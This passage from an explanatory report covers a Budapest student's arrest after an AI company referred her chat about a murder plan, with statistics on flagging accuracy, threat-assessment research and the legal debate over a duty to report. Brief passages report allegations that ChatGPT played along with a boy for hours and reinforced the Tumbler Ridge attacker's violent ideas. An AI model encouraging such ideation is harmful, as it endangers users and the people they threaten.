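- **Flight.** The suspect has tried to escape or hide, or it is reasonable to assume that she would. A foreigner may find it easier to leave the country, but the student had lived in Hungary for years and the police knew her address.
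- **Interference with evidence.** The suspect might destroy evidence or put pressure on witnesses. Police already had her phone and computer and the content of the chat, so she could destroy little, although she could still have approached the intended victim.
- **Further crime.** It is reasonable to assume that she would carry out the crime she prepared, continue it, or commit another one punishable by imprisonment. This is the obvious ground for a suspected murder plan, and it depends on the same doubtful question of what she really wanted.

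Even then, a court may order detention only if milder measures would not be enough. It can instead issue a restraining order, which forbids contact with a particular person, or impose criminal supervision, which can confine someone to a home or an area or require them to report to the police. It can combine the two, and it can have the police monitor compliance with a tracking device.

The police propose detention, but before an indictment a court can order it only if the prosecution asks. Once prosecutors decided not to ask for any restriction, there was little legal basis for keeping the student in custody, because her custody depended on the prospect of a court ordering one. The only step the intended victim can take herself is to apply for a restraining order, and the prosecution must forward her application to the court.

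### What the release means

The student's release is not an acquittal, because only a court can acquit her, and only after she has been charged. The police did not say in their statement that the investigation had ended.

Release is also a poor measure of how serious the evidence is. The man in Palm Beach County left jail on bail after two days, despite the screenshots, and later pleaded guilty. The Vas county teenager also stayed free, despite the blades in his home. But he was a minor, and hirado.hu's *Iskolai mészárlással és öngyilkosság fenyegetőző diákot fogtak el Vas vármegyében* (2025) reports that the police alerted the child welfare authority, so others may have been watching over him.

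The prosecution has not published its reasons. Several explanations fit the known facts:

- Prosecutors may have doubted that there was a reasonable suspicion at all, either because writing to a chatbot did not look like preparation or because they saw no sign of a real purpose.
- They may have accepted the suspicion but found none of the grounds for detention. A student with a fixed address, whose devices the police had seized and whose plan was now known, may not have seemed likely to flee or to attack anyone.
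- They may have thought that a restraining order or criminal supervision would protect the woman well enough. Nobody has reported such an order, but the police statement does not rule one out.
- They may have considered the evidence too thin to put before a judge on Friday morning and decided to wait for the analysis of her phone and computer.
- Something unpublished may have counted in her favour, such as the rest of the conversation, her state of health, or what the intended victim told the police.

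Several of these could be true at once. The prosecution can still ask a court to detain her later, but the police cannot take her into custody again on the same suspicion unless something new emerges, such as a search history or a message found on her devices.

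## How often a reported threat is real

Prosecutors could decide whether to detain the student by looking at the evidence about her. A company that scans the conversations of hundreds of millions of users will mostly flag people who are not going to attack anyone, even if its software is very accurate, because real attackers are so rare.

A "real" threat can mean one that the user actually wrote or one that the user was going to carry out. A reviewer can usually establish whether the user wrote it by reading the whole conversation, but the text alone rarely shows whether the user would have acted. If the Budapest student was never going to act, the referral was a false alarm, however frightening the messages were.

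### Sensitivity, false alarm rate and predictive value

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous users whom it flags. If ten users are going to attack someone and the software flags nine of them, its sensitivity is 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless users whom it flags anyway.
- Predictive value is the share of flagged users who really are dangerous.

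The share of flagged users who are dangerous depends on how common dangerous users are, as well as on the detector. The same detector could be right about most of the people it flags among violent offenders but wrong about nearly everyone it flags among the general public.

### A worked example

More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If one in a million of them will try to kill or seriously injure someone in the next three months and will write about it to ChatGPT first, that is about 900 people. The true rate is unknown. Homicide worldwide is more common than this assumed rate, but most killers presumably do not tell a chatbot beforehand.

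If the software flags 90% of dangerous users and one in a thousand of the others over those three months, it would flag 810 of the 900 dangerous users and miss 90. It would also flag about 900,000 users who aren't dangerous. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users would attack anyone.

These assumptions are already generous to the software. Any of the several hundred messages someone sends in three months could trigger a false alarm, so to flag only one harmless user in 1,000, the software would have to be wrong about far fewer than one harmless message in 1,000. If the false alarm rate per user were a hundred times lower, at one in 100,000, the software would flag about 9,000 harmless users, and eleven out of twelve flags would still be false alarms.

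Human review helps a great deal at first, because reviewers can recognise a thriller, a song lyric or a question about a film. If nine-tenths of the 900,000 false alarms are of this kind, and reviewers dismiss all of them without dismissing any dangerous users, that leaves the 810 people who would attack and 90,000 who wrote something that reads like a serious threat but would not act on it. The predictive value rises about tenfold, to one in 112.

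To improve on that, reviewers have to predict who will act. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) studied people in Australia convicted of threatening to kill. Its statistical model identified 67% of those who later committed violence and wrongly flagged 29% of those who did not. This section assumes that a company's reviewers do equally well.

| Stage | Would attack | Would not attack | Share who would attack |
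|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 900 | About 900 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 810 | About 900,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Left after reviewers dismiss harmless text | 810 | 90,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Left after reviewers predict who will act | 543 | 26,100 | 1 in 49 |

The last step roughly doubles the predictive value but drops 267 people who would attack. Reviewers would probably do worse, because the Australian model used psychiatric and criminal records that a chatbot company does not have.

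In Australia the same model had a predictive value of 64%. The model was no more accurate there than in the example, but its predictive value was higher because 44% of the people in the study later committed violence.

The example ends with more than 26,000 people to report, while OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in a quarter. Either the assumed numbers are far too high or OpenAI requires much stronger evidence before it goes to the police. Requiring stronger evidence would make each referral more likely to be right, but it would also miss more future attackers. The student's case had presumably passed a company's review before it reached the FBI, so the odds of one in 1,100 for a flag alone do not apply to her, and nobody has published the odds for people at her stage.

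### What people do after threatening to kill

Warren and colleagues checked police records for 613 people ten years after they were convicted of threats to kill in the state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994. By then 44% had a conviction for a violent offence. Nineteen people, or 3%, had committed a homicide, which is over a hundred times the rate expected by chance, and eight more had convictions for attempted murder. In 14% of cases the original victim was later threatened again or assaulted. Five of the original victims were killed by the person who had threatened them.

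Many of these people had committed more serious offences along with the threat. Among those convicted only or mainly of the threat, and not sent to prison for it, about a third were later violent and 2.4% committed a homicide. An older study by MacDonald, which the Australian researchers cite, followed 100 psychiatric patients referred after threats to kill. After five years, three had killed someone and four had killed themselves.

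The strongest sign of later violence in the Australian group was substance misuse, which multiplied the odds by about five. Contact with psychiatric services and a young age at first conviction also raised the odds. Surprisingly, the odds were roughly four times as high for people without earlier convictions as for people with them.

These findings are weak evidence about the Budapest student, even if she was drunk. The study counted diagnoses of substance misuse and drug or alcohol convictions, rather than drinking on one evening, and only 48 of its 613 subjects were women. The threats were also different. In Victoria a threat to kill was an offence only if it frightened the victim, and most offenders had spoken their threats aloud. The target of the Budapest plan may not have known about the chat until police identified her.

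The homicide rate seems likely to be lower among people who write such things to a chatbot than among people who make threats in person, because they have not confronted anyone and people easily type things they would never say to someone's face. It could also be higher, because someone who shouts a threat may only want to frighten the other person, which a private plan cannot do. No follow-up study of chatbot users has settled the question.

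### What attackers say beforehand

Researchers can also start with people who carried out an attack and look for earlier warnings. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) used diaries, court transcripts, news reports and other public records to study 170 people who committed mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone they intended to do harm, including 12 of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools.

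Threat assessment specialists call this leakage, which means revealing to a third party an intent to harm a target. Most of the 79 did so in person, often to a colleague, wife or girlfriend, and ten did so online. Only 35 had mentioned a shooting, while the other 44 had spoken of violence more generally. That supports OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a target, a means and a time, although vague talk of violence is also much more common among people who never hurt anyone.

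The study has no comparison group of people who talked about violence and did not act, so it cannot show how often such talk leads to violence. Nearly every school shooter told someone, but that doesn't mean nearly every pupil who talks about a shooting will carry one out. The study does suggest a limit on the share of attackers that software could detect. More than half of the attackers studied were reticent with other people, and if attackers were equally reticent with chatbots, software would have nothing to detect in most cases. But some people may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a colleague.

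A warning can also come too late. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, identifies only one instance of leakage, a post the attacker published about a minute before he entered the synagogue. No company could have reviewed it and reached the police in that time.

None of these studies covers statements to chatbots, which may not count as leakage. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, uses a broader concept that includes fantasies and preparations, but only if other people who might disapprove could observe them early enough to intervene. A chat meets that condition only because the company's staff may read it. The user may not think of the staff as an audience, so findings about people who confide in a friend, perhaps hoping the friend will stop them, may not apply.

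### How well models judge violent intent

Recent studies of language models mostly test whether a model recognises violent thoughts in a text. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) comes closest to testing what a company's flagging software does, because it uses real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 20 messages, a model applied the label "violent thoughts" to all eight messages that most human readers had given that label, and to two of the other twelve. The sample is too small to establish an error rate, but mislabelling two in every twelve such messages would be unworkable for a company with 900 million users.

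*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models marked a harmless saying as unsafe because it contained a swear word. They also passed a text that broke the rules on incitement, apparently because it lacked the usual wording of a threat. Models might make the first mistake when a drunk user swears, and would be more likely to make the second when someone calmly describes a planned attack.

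Grading the danger is harder than noticing it. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were good at recognising partner violence in short case descriptions based on people's own experiences, and largely agreed with those people about its severity. For suicide risk, the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that chatbots agreed reasonably well with clinicians about very low and very high risks but did badly in between. In one of the studies it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, whatever the urgency. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But a company's difficult referral decisions also tend to involve intermediate risks, since reviewers need little help with an obvious joke or a man who writes that he is on his way with a gun.

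All these studies compare a model's answer with a human's opinion of the text. None of them tracked what the users did afterwards, so they can't show how well anyone predicts attacks.

Even less is known about the companies' human reviewers. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. They also cite a 2026 article by Christakis, who noted that the companies largely do not disclose their error rates.

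Reviewers could probably improve their predictions most with facts from outside the conversation. Mother Jones (2026) reports that before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, local police knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker, while OpenAI knew what she had written to ChatGPT. Together, these would have been stronger evidence than either alone.

### What became of the people reported

Two American cases from August 2026 show how little the outcome of a case can reveal about the danger. In one, San Antonio police acted on an FBI alert and arrested a man over questions to an Anthropic chatbot about shooting at an elementary school. Tom's Hardware does not explain how the FBI found out, though Anthropic is the most likely source. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) reports bail of $250,000. Descriptions of the chat range from "queries" to a threat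 and a plan, and no court is known to have decided which is accurate.

The other case concerns the San Francisco user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned the account and told the police after four days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI* (2026). The police had not arrested or charged him by early September. He told a newspaper that he had not been serious.

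Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, cites a report that Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the messages because of its internal policy. If so, the police had to decide what to do without the main evidence, and their inaction is not a good reason to conclude that the San Francisco man was less dangerous than the San Antonio man. Somewhat reassuringly, the research that Warren and colleagues summarise broadly suggests that threats against public figures do not help to predict an attack.

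The clearest apparent false alarm so far comes from South Korea. On 24 November a man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship explosives there as cargo. Anthropic informed the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* reports that officers searched his flat near Seoul on 2 December, with a tactical unit standing by, and found no explosives. He said he had been joking. The police decided that there was no danger and ended the operation, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) adds that they were still considering whether he could face charges. If he is convicted, statistics could count the case as a successful prosecution even though he may have been harmless.

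Anthropic was the target in this case, and its chief executive was the target in the San Francisco case. A company may report threats against its own staff more readily than threats against strangers, so these two cases may not be typical of its referrals.

### Why the news is a poor sample

The outcome is publicly known in at least eight cases since May 2026 in which a company reported a user, or probably did. Police made arrests in six: Palm Beach County, Espírito Santo in Brazil, San Antonio, Győr, Lee County and Budapest. They arrested nobody in San Francisco or South Korea. The Palm Beach County case ended in a guilty plea, and no convictions are known in the others.

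Six of the eight cases led to an arrest, but that does not mean three-quarters of all referrals do. An arrest leaves court records and often a police announcement, whereas a police visit that ends with an apology usually leaves neither. Scott and Cienfuegos (2026), in *School threat or hoax?*, make a similar point about school threats in San Antonio, where much of the investigation happens out of public view. Of the eight cases, only the one in Győr could be among OpenAI's about 200 referrals from July to September, because the others either involved Anthropic or came at another time.

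News coverage is just as selective about companies' decisions not to report someone. Tumbler Ridge became known around the world because the user of a banned account killed eight people. If OpenAI banned a thousand similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, newspapers had no reason to write about them. Nobody can calculate how dangerous such an account was without knowing how many of those harmless cases there were.

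### How to measure prevented attacks

Suppose OpenAI refers a man to police because he described how he would kill his neighbour. Police visit him, and a year later the neighbour is unharmed. The visit may have stopped the man, or he may never have meant it, so the absence of an attack does not show that the referral prevented one. OpenAI's statement that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots therefore needs other evidence.

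The best evidence would come from comparing reported users with similar users whom nobody reported. Choosing at random whom to report would be indefensible, because it would mean deliberately withholding warnings. But the users OpenAI banned for violent content under its old criteria and did not refer to police could serve as a rough comparison group. Checking how many of them later committed violence would give researchers a rough estimate of what happens without a police visit. Researchers would need police records from many countries and a lawful way to match them with the accounts, which would be hard to arrange.

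Signs of preparation outside the chat, such as a newly bought weapon, are weaker evidence that police interrupted a real plan, but they are easier to collect.

Several ordinary counts would also help, if companies and police published them together:

- **Flags**, with the number of users behind them. Compared with referrals, they would show how many cases reviewers dismiss.
- **Referrals**, by country and type of threat.
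- **Arrests and charges.** These show how police and prosecutors responded. Where the words themselves can be the crime, as in Florida, a charge does not show that an attack was coming.
- **Convictions**, with those for threats kept apart from those for preparing or attempting violence.
- **Cases closed without charge**, and the reason. This is the nearest thing to a count of false alarms, provided that it separates people whom police considered harmless from those against whom they lacked evidence.
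- **Attackers whom the company did not report**, although they had written about violence to its chatbot. Sensitivity cannot be estimated without them.

Some police offices already publish a few such numbers. The FBI's Houston office investigated three school threats early in the new school year, two of which led to arrests, and received 42 tips the year before, according to FOX 26 Houston's *FBI Houston reports arrests for school threats* (2026). Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from police. The report does not count referrals Anthropic makes itself.

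## Whether companies should have to report threats

The company in the Budapest case told the FBI about its user. No known law required this, although EU rules may have required the company to notify a European authority. OpenAI and Anthropic also treat reporting a user to law enforcement as their own decision. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had banned the shooter without telling the police. Since the shooting, some politicians have pressed for a law requiring companies to report dangerous users.

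### The protection a chat has today

The debate borrows its main ideas from the law on therapists and lawyers.

- **Confidentiality** is a duty not to pass on what someone has told you. Chatbot users have a weak form of it, because privacy law and the company's own terms restrict disclosure but leave wide exceptions. Anthropic's policy of 10 September, which Tom's Hardware quotes, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm even to property.
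- **Legal privilege** keeps certain conversations, such as those between lawyer and client, out of court even if a prosecutor wants them. Conversations with a chatbot generally don't have it, according to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*.
- **A duty to warn** obliges someone who learns of a danger to alert the person at risk, the police or both. It protects the intended victim rather than the speaker. Whether chatbot companies have such a duty in American law is an open question.

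The AZB describes a student in Missouri who reportedly told ChatGPT that he had damaged 17 parked cars and asked whether he would go to jail. He let police search his phone, where they found the chat, and it became evidence against him.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that conversations with chatbots should be confidential. Confidentiality would not necessarily rule out reporting threats. In California, even a therapist's patient loses the legal privilege protecting their conversations if the therapist reasonably believes the patient is dangerous and disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor quoted by The AZB, suggests comparing a chat about a crime to a conversation between accomplices, which generally has no such protection. This comparison fits better when the chatbot helps with the plan than when it refuses.

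### The ruling on therapists

The American duty to warn comes from a killing in Berkeley. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him to a mental hospital. Officers detained him briefly, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

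This account comes from her parents' complaint, which the judges had to take as true at that stage. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California allowed the parents to sue the therapists for failing to warn, without finding that the therapists had been negligent. It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, notify the police or do something else.

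The court let the parents sue even though the therapists had already told the police. It also held that the police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. A chatbot company under the same rule therefore could not assume that reporting a threat to the FBI would always be enough.

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it, and four that recognise no such duty. California wrote the duty into statute in 1985. Therapists there now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

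The ruling does not clearly extend to a chatbot company, because the court relied on conditions that such a company only partly meets.

American common law generally does not require anyone to control another person or warn of what that person might do. The court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients, and it cited older cases in which doctors had to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and does not examine them as a doctor would. It receives their confidences, reads some of them and controls users' access, but that looks more like running a service than treating a patient.

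The company might owe a duty of care even without a special relationship if its product added to the danger. The court restated the general principle that people owe this duty to anyone their conduct foreseeably endangers. If a chatbot improved a user's plan, the victim's family could argue that the company helped create the risk and did not merely fail to report it.

Psychiatric associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a wrong prediction is not in itself negligent. Lior asks how a company's moderators could have comparable expertise. Moderators have no recognised profession whose standards a court could apply.

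Justice Mosk, who partly dissented, thought even psychiatry lacked such standards. He would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually concluded that a patient would be violent. His version would suit chatbot companies better, because a court would only need to establish what the reviewers concluded.

The Budapest case fits the condition of an identifiable victim well, because police found the woman from the user's description, much as the psychologist could have found Tarasoff. Published descriptions of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account mention gun violence but no particular target. Lior notes that since 1976 some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link between the danger and a particular victim.

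### The argument for a duty

Fortune (2026) summarises the reasoning behind Tarasoff as an obligation on people who have special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it. Applied to chatbot companies, the argument has four premises, each open to an objection:

1. **The company learns of a danger.** Its software flags a conversation and its staff read it. But what they learn is that someone typed something alarming, and most people who do so never attack anyone.
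2. **It can warn at small cost.** British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But the call is cheap only after staff have worked out which of many alarming users to report, and the user bears most of the cost if they are wrong.
3. **A warning may save a life.** Police can visit the user, and the intended victim can lock her windows or stay somewhere else. But the campus police in Berkeley received a warning and released Poddar.
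4. **Whoever can save a life at small cost must try.** As a moral rule this is hard to reject. But the law usually does not enforce it against strangers, and companies facing penalties may report people mainly to protect themselves.

Warnings sometimes fail, but that is a poor reason not to give them. The objection to the first premise is more serious. The Tarasoff court accepted unnecessary warnings as "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims", but it had in mind a therapist who knows the patient and has few other patients. A company that scans hundreds of millions of accounts would give far more unnecessary warnings for each one that helped.

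A duty could also backfire. Lior warns that if only companies that know of a threat have to act, some may stop monitoring to avoid knowing. She expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, and favours a narrow duty covering conversations that a company's software has already flagged.

OpenAI has committed to notifying police of credible and imminent risks, so a law requiring companies to report the same risks would add few referrals from OpenAI. It would have more effect on companies with no such policy. It would also let a court or regulator review a decision that OpenAI now makes alone.

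### The argument against a duty

If people know that a company must report them, some will stop confiding in its chatbot, including people a conversation might have calmed. The therapists' lawyers made the same argument in Tarasoff. GoodTherapy's *Tarasoff v. Regents* asserts that the ruling did not change psychotherapy much, but a page on a therapy website is weak evidence.

Some better evidence supports the worry. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that introduced duties for therapists at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, but therapists may also have turned away patients who seemed dangerous, which has no close parallel with chatbots. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that fewer people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after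 the June 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. That study concerned reading rather than confiding, and neither study shows how chatbot users would respond to a reporting law.

Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that companies already scan chats and refer users, so a law would add little to the deterrent. They can also question whether chatbots calm people, since a chatbot might instead play along for hours, as ChatGPT reportedly did with the boy in Texas.

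Opponents also argue that a duty would send armed police to the homes of innocent people. The South Korean man who said he had been joking about a bomb had his flat searched while a tactical unit stood by. Supporters usually reply that a frightening visit is better than a death. The Tarasoff majority thought it uncertain how much a warning harms the patient, and stressed that warning a victim does not deprive the patient of liberty. That reasoning is weaker when the warning goes to police, who can make an arrest.

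Another objection is that companies would be doing police work without a judge's approval. Police normally need a legal order to read someone's chats, but a company can read them and then hand them over. The Canadian legal scholar Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges. He points out that an earlier Canadian bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content.

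A law could meet part of this objection by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. American law already does this for child sexual abuse material. But an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, while a company that finds a threat in a chat has to predict whether the user will act on it. Lior also warns that an overly broad duty could lead to searches that violate the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. The amendment does not normally bind private companies, but it can if the government makes them search on its behalf. A badly written duty could therefore make some chats harder to use in court.

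### Who wants what

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, faults OpenAI for not warning the police and says companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. She has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology. Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI.

Some other bereaved parents want companies to alert someone closer to the user than the police. The Los Angeles Times' *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide* (2026) reports that Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam killed himself in April 2025 after sharing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, campaigned for California bills under which operators would notify parents. His family alleges in their lawsuit that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the company did not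 alert his parents, according to Nhando's *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a civil liberties group, wants the Canadian Parliament to reject the current bill on chatbots, arguing that vague duties would encourage companies to censor too much. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, it asks what happens when chatbot companies become intermediaries between users and the police.

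Police comments have mostly been warnings to users. The sheriff of Lee County, Florida, whose office a woman allegedly threatened in a chat with Claude, said that what people tell a chatbot is "never truly anonymous". The Hungarian police gave similar advice after the Budapest arrest. In these comments, neither said whether companies should have to report threats.

Lior supports a narrow duty to report threats, while Geist opposes mandatory reporting. Diab thinks developers could prevent some violence by notifying the police, but warns that reporting every suspicious message would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Matthew Trail, an American legal scholar in Germany, objects to using chatbots to predict crimes and questions whether companies should collect more personal data to improve such predictions.

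### Self-harm and threats to others

In August 2026, OpenAI still did not report conversations about self-harm to the police, citing privacy, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

Threats against others differ from talk of suicide because the person threatened has no say in the risk. This is a better reason for treating them differently than privacy alone, since both kinds of conversation are equally private. The number of people who write about suicide also matters. The Spokesman-Review's *WA considers requiring AI companies to add mental health safeguards* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, and no police force could visit them all.

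Some users write about harming both themselves and others, like the man in Palm Beach County who wrote about killing his former girlfriend and then himself. A company that treats such a conversation only as a suicide risk may never warn the other people in danger.

Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, perhaps by letting adult users name an emergency contact. She discusses a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. The son killed himself. The company could have warned an emergency contact without involving the police, though a user in crisis may not have named one.

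### The lawsuits

A court could create a duty to report before any legislature does. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It accuses them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. The province and the local school district want an order to change ChatGPT and damages that include the cost of a new school.

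Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the main dispute about the warning. The province and the victims' families allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who had found a credible risk, while OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its standard. If the province is right, the case might satisfy even Justice Mosk's narrower version of the duty.

OpenAI has defended its decision partly on privacy grounds. But its privacy policy for users outside the United States and Europe, including the version in force in June 2025, allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require a referral, and the court will have to decide whether the law did. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it. It already faced 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting.

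The province also claims that ChatGPT was defective and reinforced the attacker's violent ideas. That would make OpenAI partly responsible for the danger, and the court might not have to decide whether there was a special relationship. A win on this claim would push companies to change their chatbots but would not establish that they have to call the police.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, citing the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Rinkerman (2026) calls it the first such lawsuit by an American state and notes that Florida has also opened a criminal investigation. In the autumn the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from creating new models without independent oversight and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Neither request would create a general duty to report threats.

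### The bills

Canada has come closest to considering a reporting duty, but its government decided against one for now. It introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), the bill would make chatbot operators publish "the criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to notify police of a risk of death or serious injury. The words "if any" mean an operator could have no such process. Operators would also have to publish how many notifications they made and in what circumstances.

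A later review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. Geist gives the interval as five years, while DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a review of the whole act within three years and then every five years. Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms* explains that the new regulator could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police.

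The bill does impose a duty towards the user. If someone expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. The same applies to suicidal thoughts. This might help an angry or drunk user, but it would not warn the person they had written about.

Geist thinks the bill's definition would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because it depends on whether a system can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, regardless of what its makers intended. By early November the House of Commons had debated the bill for three days and committee hearings were about to begin, according to a post by Geist. Even if the bill passes quickly, DLA Piper expects the full rules to take years, because regulations must first settle many details.

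American bills have concentrated on children and self-harm:

- **California.** Assembly Bill 2023 and Senate Bill 1119, as presented in April 2026, would require companion chatbots to refer suicidal minors to crisis services. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator would have to notify the parent within 24 hours.
- **Colorado.** House Bill 1263, as introduced in February, would make companies tell the attorney general how often their chatbots flag suicidal or self-harming behaviour, according to KUNC's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026). These would be counts rather than reports about individuals.
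- **Washington.** House Bill 2225 and Senate Bill 5984, as proposed, would require procedures for detecting self-harm and information about crisis services.
- **Congress.** The GUARD Act would require age checks and ban minors from companion chatbots. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April. The CHATBOT Act, introduced the same month, deals with parental controls and transparency.

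Published descriptions of these bills do not mention a duty to report threats against others to the police. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may already impose such a duty, if chatbots count as hosting services. A court ruling on that question could affect companies sooner than any of the American bills.

### Both arguments in the Budapest case

The argument for a duty to report fits this case better than Tumbler Ridge, because the intended victim in Budapest was identifiable. A California therapist who heard the same plan from a patient and judged it serious would have had to protect the woman.

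A therapist could have asked the student whether she meant it, noticed that she was drunk, and spoken to her again the next day, while the company had only her account. Its staff may have been right to report her even if they were wrong about what she would do, because nobody could investigate her intentions until someone reported her.

A legal duty to report threats would probably have changed little about this referral, since the company made it without one. A duty might have made the company act sooner, but the date of the chat is unknown. A duty modelled on Tarasoff would also have required reasonable care to protect the woman, whom the company may not have known how to reach.

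The objections matter more in the student's case. If she never meant to hurt anyone, she was arrested because of how a private company interpreted a drunken conversation, apparently without a judge reviewing the evidence. A reporting law would not prevent this from happening to someone else. Rules on how police respond would do more. For example, they could require police to obtain the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, before making an arrest, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
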